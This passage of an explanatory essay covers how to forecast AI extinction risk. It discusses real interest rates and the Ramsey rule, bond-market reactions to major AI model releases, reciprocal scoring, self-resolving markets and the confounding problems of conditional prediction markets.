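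Caplan adds that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and he thinks doomers would do so if they took their own view seriously. This is fair to someone who expects the world to end within a few years, but not to most people who worry about AI. The concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration put the risk of existential catastrophe at 20% by 2100. Even if all of that were a risk of extinction in the next 20 years, it would come to about 1.1% a year, far too little to justify a loan at 5%.

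### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

If enough investors did expect extinction soon, their saving and borrowing would affect everyone's interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that the bond market already provides a forecast of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. People have little reason to save if they expect to be dead. They also have little reason to save if they expect to be fabulously rich. Either belief means that people lend less and want to borrow more, so real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, should rise. The simplest version is known as the Ramsey rule:

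r = ρ + σg

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. The term *ρ* is how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it, and *σ* is how strongly they prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

Chow and colleagues' fuller model allows for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. Using Ajeya Cotra's updated forecast for the date and assuming a 15% chance that such AI would cause extinction, the model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Since the model's rate is too high even without AI, the difference of about three points between its two estimates matters more than their level. An even chance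 of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 points. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets gave very little probability to its arrival within ten years.

This method doesn't require anyone to survive to collect a payout, because people who expect to die in 2040 can act on that belief today by saving less. The market is also very large, and anyone who thinks interest rates are too low can bet on a rise by selling borrowed government bonds and buying them back for less once rates have risen. Chow and colleagues estimated that correcting a three-percentage-point error in rates would be worth about $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

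But that bet pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to enjoy the profit. If AI kills everyone without much warning, rates never rise and, once again, the trader can't collect. Borrowing and spending would still make sense, but a few worried people can't borrow enough to move the bond market.

Interest rates also respond in nearly the same way to utopia and to extinction. When Chow and colleagues changed the chance that transformative AI would kill everyone from 0% to 100%, the model's rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The risks that most forecasters discuss are too small to detect in interest rates. Spread evenly over the years, the concerned group's 20% risk by 2100 would add about 0.29 percentage points to real rates, even if all of that risk were of extinction. The skeptics' 0.12% would add less than 0.002 points. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury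 Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), the 10-year real rate in the United States rose by 0.29 points between November 6 and November 16, 2026, so a change in bond prices to reflect either group's view could go unnoticed.

The real interest rate is more useful as a check on claims of explosive growth. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years. That is 1.15 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022, about the increase the 2023 model would predict from a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But he thought central banks' fight against inflation probably explained the rise since the pandemic, and AI companies' borrowing to build data centers was probably pushing rates up too. In his view, rates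 still rule out a strong expectation of 30% growth soon, but 5% growth would be hard to detect.

### Objections, and a test around AI releases

The paper version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), finds that higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates in data covering dozens of countries. The evidence on extinction risk is indirect, because nobody can observe how that risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues cite research on Huntington's disease, which shortens life considerably. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, so expecting a shorter life seems to make people invest less in their future.

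The paper also describes cases in which growth wouldn't raise rates. If people are unsure whether AI will make them richer or poorer, they may save more as a precaution. When the uncertainty has a particular bell-shaped form, the rule becomes:

r = ρ + σg − ½σ² × (variance of growth)

The prospect of abundance also might not raise rates if AI keeps inventing new things that people badly want, or if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbors. The prospect of extinction would still raise them in either case.

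Maresca, who also ran the simulated prediction markets, has shown that interest rates could even fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets drops to nearly zero. The rate can fall because the gains go to owners of risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to be poorer, so they save more.

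Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors expected transformative AI and rates followed the Ramsey rule, an impressive release should have raised long-term rates. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

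To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. Within 15 trading days on each side of a release, the fall in rates was unusually large compared with the random dates (p = .039, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond). With 30 days on each side, the evidence was weaker (p = .13). They also sorted the releases by how Metaculus's forecast date for general AI changed. The fall in rates was concentrated in the 17 cases where that date moved closer, with no clear change in the other 13.

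Taken literally, the standard model implies that good news about AI made investors expect either *less* growth or a lower chance of extinction or limitless abundance. If the lower chance alone explained the average fall, each release would have had to reduce the yearly chance by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases this adds up to 2.9 points, so investors' initial estimate would have had to be at least 2.9% a year, which is hard to believe.

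Andrews and Farboodi can also reject a changing chance of extinction or abundance as the whole explanation, because ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked bonds that pay out on the same date. Scenarios in which money is worthless add nothing to either bond's price, so a change in their probability can't affect the ratio between the two prices.

This leaves explanations like Maresca's. Another is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of the gain. A third is that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer, but the cost of insuring against a US default barely changed around the releases. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) followed up on an earlier version of the study. Andrews and Farboodi report that it found that rates rose instead around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can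 download and run.

Investors seem to react to AI news, even when trading assets that have no direct connection with AI. But until economists agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates, nobody can turn a bond yield into a probability.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

The remaining ways of rewarding forecasters don't require knowing the final outcome. One is *reciprocal scoring*, which the XPT used to reward people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Organizers can pay as soon as the answers are in, so forecasters don't have to survive until 2100 to be paid.

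Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *r*, and a separate group working on the same question produces a median of *m*. A logarithmic version of the payment is:

score = m × ln r + (1 − m) × ln(1 − r)

This is the ordinary logarithmic score with the group's answer in place of the outcome. The forecaster does best by reporting her expected value of *m*. If she thinks the risk is 3% and expects the other group to reach 3% as well, she does best by reporting her own belief. If she thinks it is 20% but expects the group to say 1%, her best answer is 1%. The same gap between a belief and a predicted vote caused the error in LEAP's 23%.

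A *self-resolving market* applies this idea to trading. Forecasters take turns moving the price, and the market closes at a time none of them can predict. The last price, rather than whether humanity survives, determines what the earlier forecasters earn. If a trader moves the price from 2% to 5% and it ends at 5%, she gains 0.016 nats on the logarithmic score. If later traders push it back to 2% by the close, she loses 0.012 nats. She can expect to gain from the move if she thinks the final price will average above about 3.3%.

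A trader can still do best by answering honestly if later traders know everything she knows, and perhaps more. A person's forecast should equal the average of their own possible future forecasts, as Carlsmith noticed when he doubled his estimate. So if a later trader is in effect a better-informed version of the first, the first trader's best guess at the later trader's answer is her own answer. This works only if the two interpret the same evidence in the same way. The later trader must also answer honestly, which is hard to ensure for the last trader because nobody comes afterward to check the answer.

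Forecasters of AI extinction fail the condition about interpretation badly. The skeptics and the concerned group shared their evidence for weeks, and their forecasts still differed widely. If forecasters were paid for predicting a reference group's answers, their forecasts would therefore depend largely on which group was chosen. A concerned forecaster who was paid for predicting the skeptics would have to hide what she believes. If she were paid for predicting her own side, she would have no reason to reconsider.

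Members of a group can also share an error without losing anything. In 2022 the superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four tests. Had the organizers paid them for predicting one another, someone who saw the progress coming and said 60% would have scored worse than someone who repeated the consensus. The results eventually exposed that mistake, but there is no such correction for extinction, so a group could settle on any number its members expect each other to give, such as a round 1% or last year's median.

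Fox suggests a related approach, which is to bet on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. One could link a series of markets, each paying according to the price in next year's market. This shortens the wait, but a trader who corrects a wrong price profits only if the next market's traders agree with her, and she loses money if they repeat the error.

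In the XPT, the AI experts who best predicted other people's answers gave much lower estimates of extinction risk than the AI experts as a whole. Perhaps people who understand others well are also better judges of risk. But many people assume that others think as they do, and those whose own views are near the middle score well by assuming this. Most participants gave low estimates, so experts with low estimates would have scored better even without trying to understand anyone else. With only five people in the top group, the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

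### Conditional markets on nearer events

Traders can also bet on events that leave survivors, and on how one such event would change the chance of another. In a *conditional market*, they might bet on whether AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 50 people by 2035 *if* the government requires licenses for training large AI models by 2030. If the government doesn't, the exchange cancels every trade and refunds the money. Traders therefore need to consider only the cases in which the government requires licenses, and the price should approach the probability of the disaster given that requirement.

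The refunds make such markets unattractive. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents, a trader thinks it is worth 25, and the condition has a 10% chance of coming true. Her expected profit is only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 cents, and she has a 90% chance of just getting her 20 cents back after years of waiting. Alexander gives refunds and the greater appeal of sports betting as reasons prediction markets have been slow to try conditional questions.

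Two ordinary contracts can provide the same information without refunds. If a contract on the license rule costs 10 cents, and one on both the rule and a disaster costs 2 cents, the implied probability of a disaster given the rule is 2 / 10 = 20%. But an error of 1 cent in the second price would change that to 10% or 30%, and spreads in thin markets are often wider than 1 cent.

Even an accurate conditional price needn't reveal what *causes* what. Suppose that AI is either dangerous or fairly safe, and that governments are more likely to require licenses if they see signs of danger:

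| | AI is dangerous | AI is fairly safe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the real situation | 20% | 80% | |
| Chance of a license rule | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| Chance of a disaster with the rule | 30% | 4% | 21% |
| Chance of a disaster without it | 40% | 5% | 7% |

The rule makes a disaster less likely whether AI is dangerous or safe. Yet accurate markets would price a disaster at 21 cents with the rule and 7 cents without it, because adopting the rule is a sign that AI is dangerous. A politician who mistook the difference in prices for the rule's effect would vote against it, even though it reduces the risk. If the government adopted the rule regardless of the danger, the overall risk would be 9.2%, compared with 12% if it never did.

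Separate markets for the dangerous case and the safe case would solve this problem if someone could write resolution criteria for "dangerous". Real decisions depend on many such factors. Alexander reports that experts see a causal forecast as a combination of many conditional forecasts that include the other factors that might matter. Human traders couldn't price so many combinations, but an AI system could forecast them all at modest cost. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

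A lottery would be simpler. If a government tossed a coin to decide on the license rule in a random 5% of cases, and the contracts counted only in those cases, adopting the rule would no longer be a sign of danger, and the prices would move to 9.2 and 12 cents. But few governments would agree to this, and traders would get their money back the other 95% of the time.
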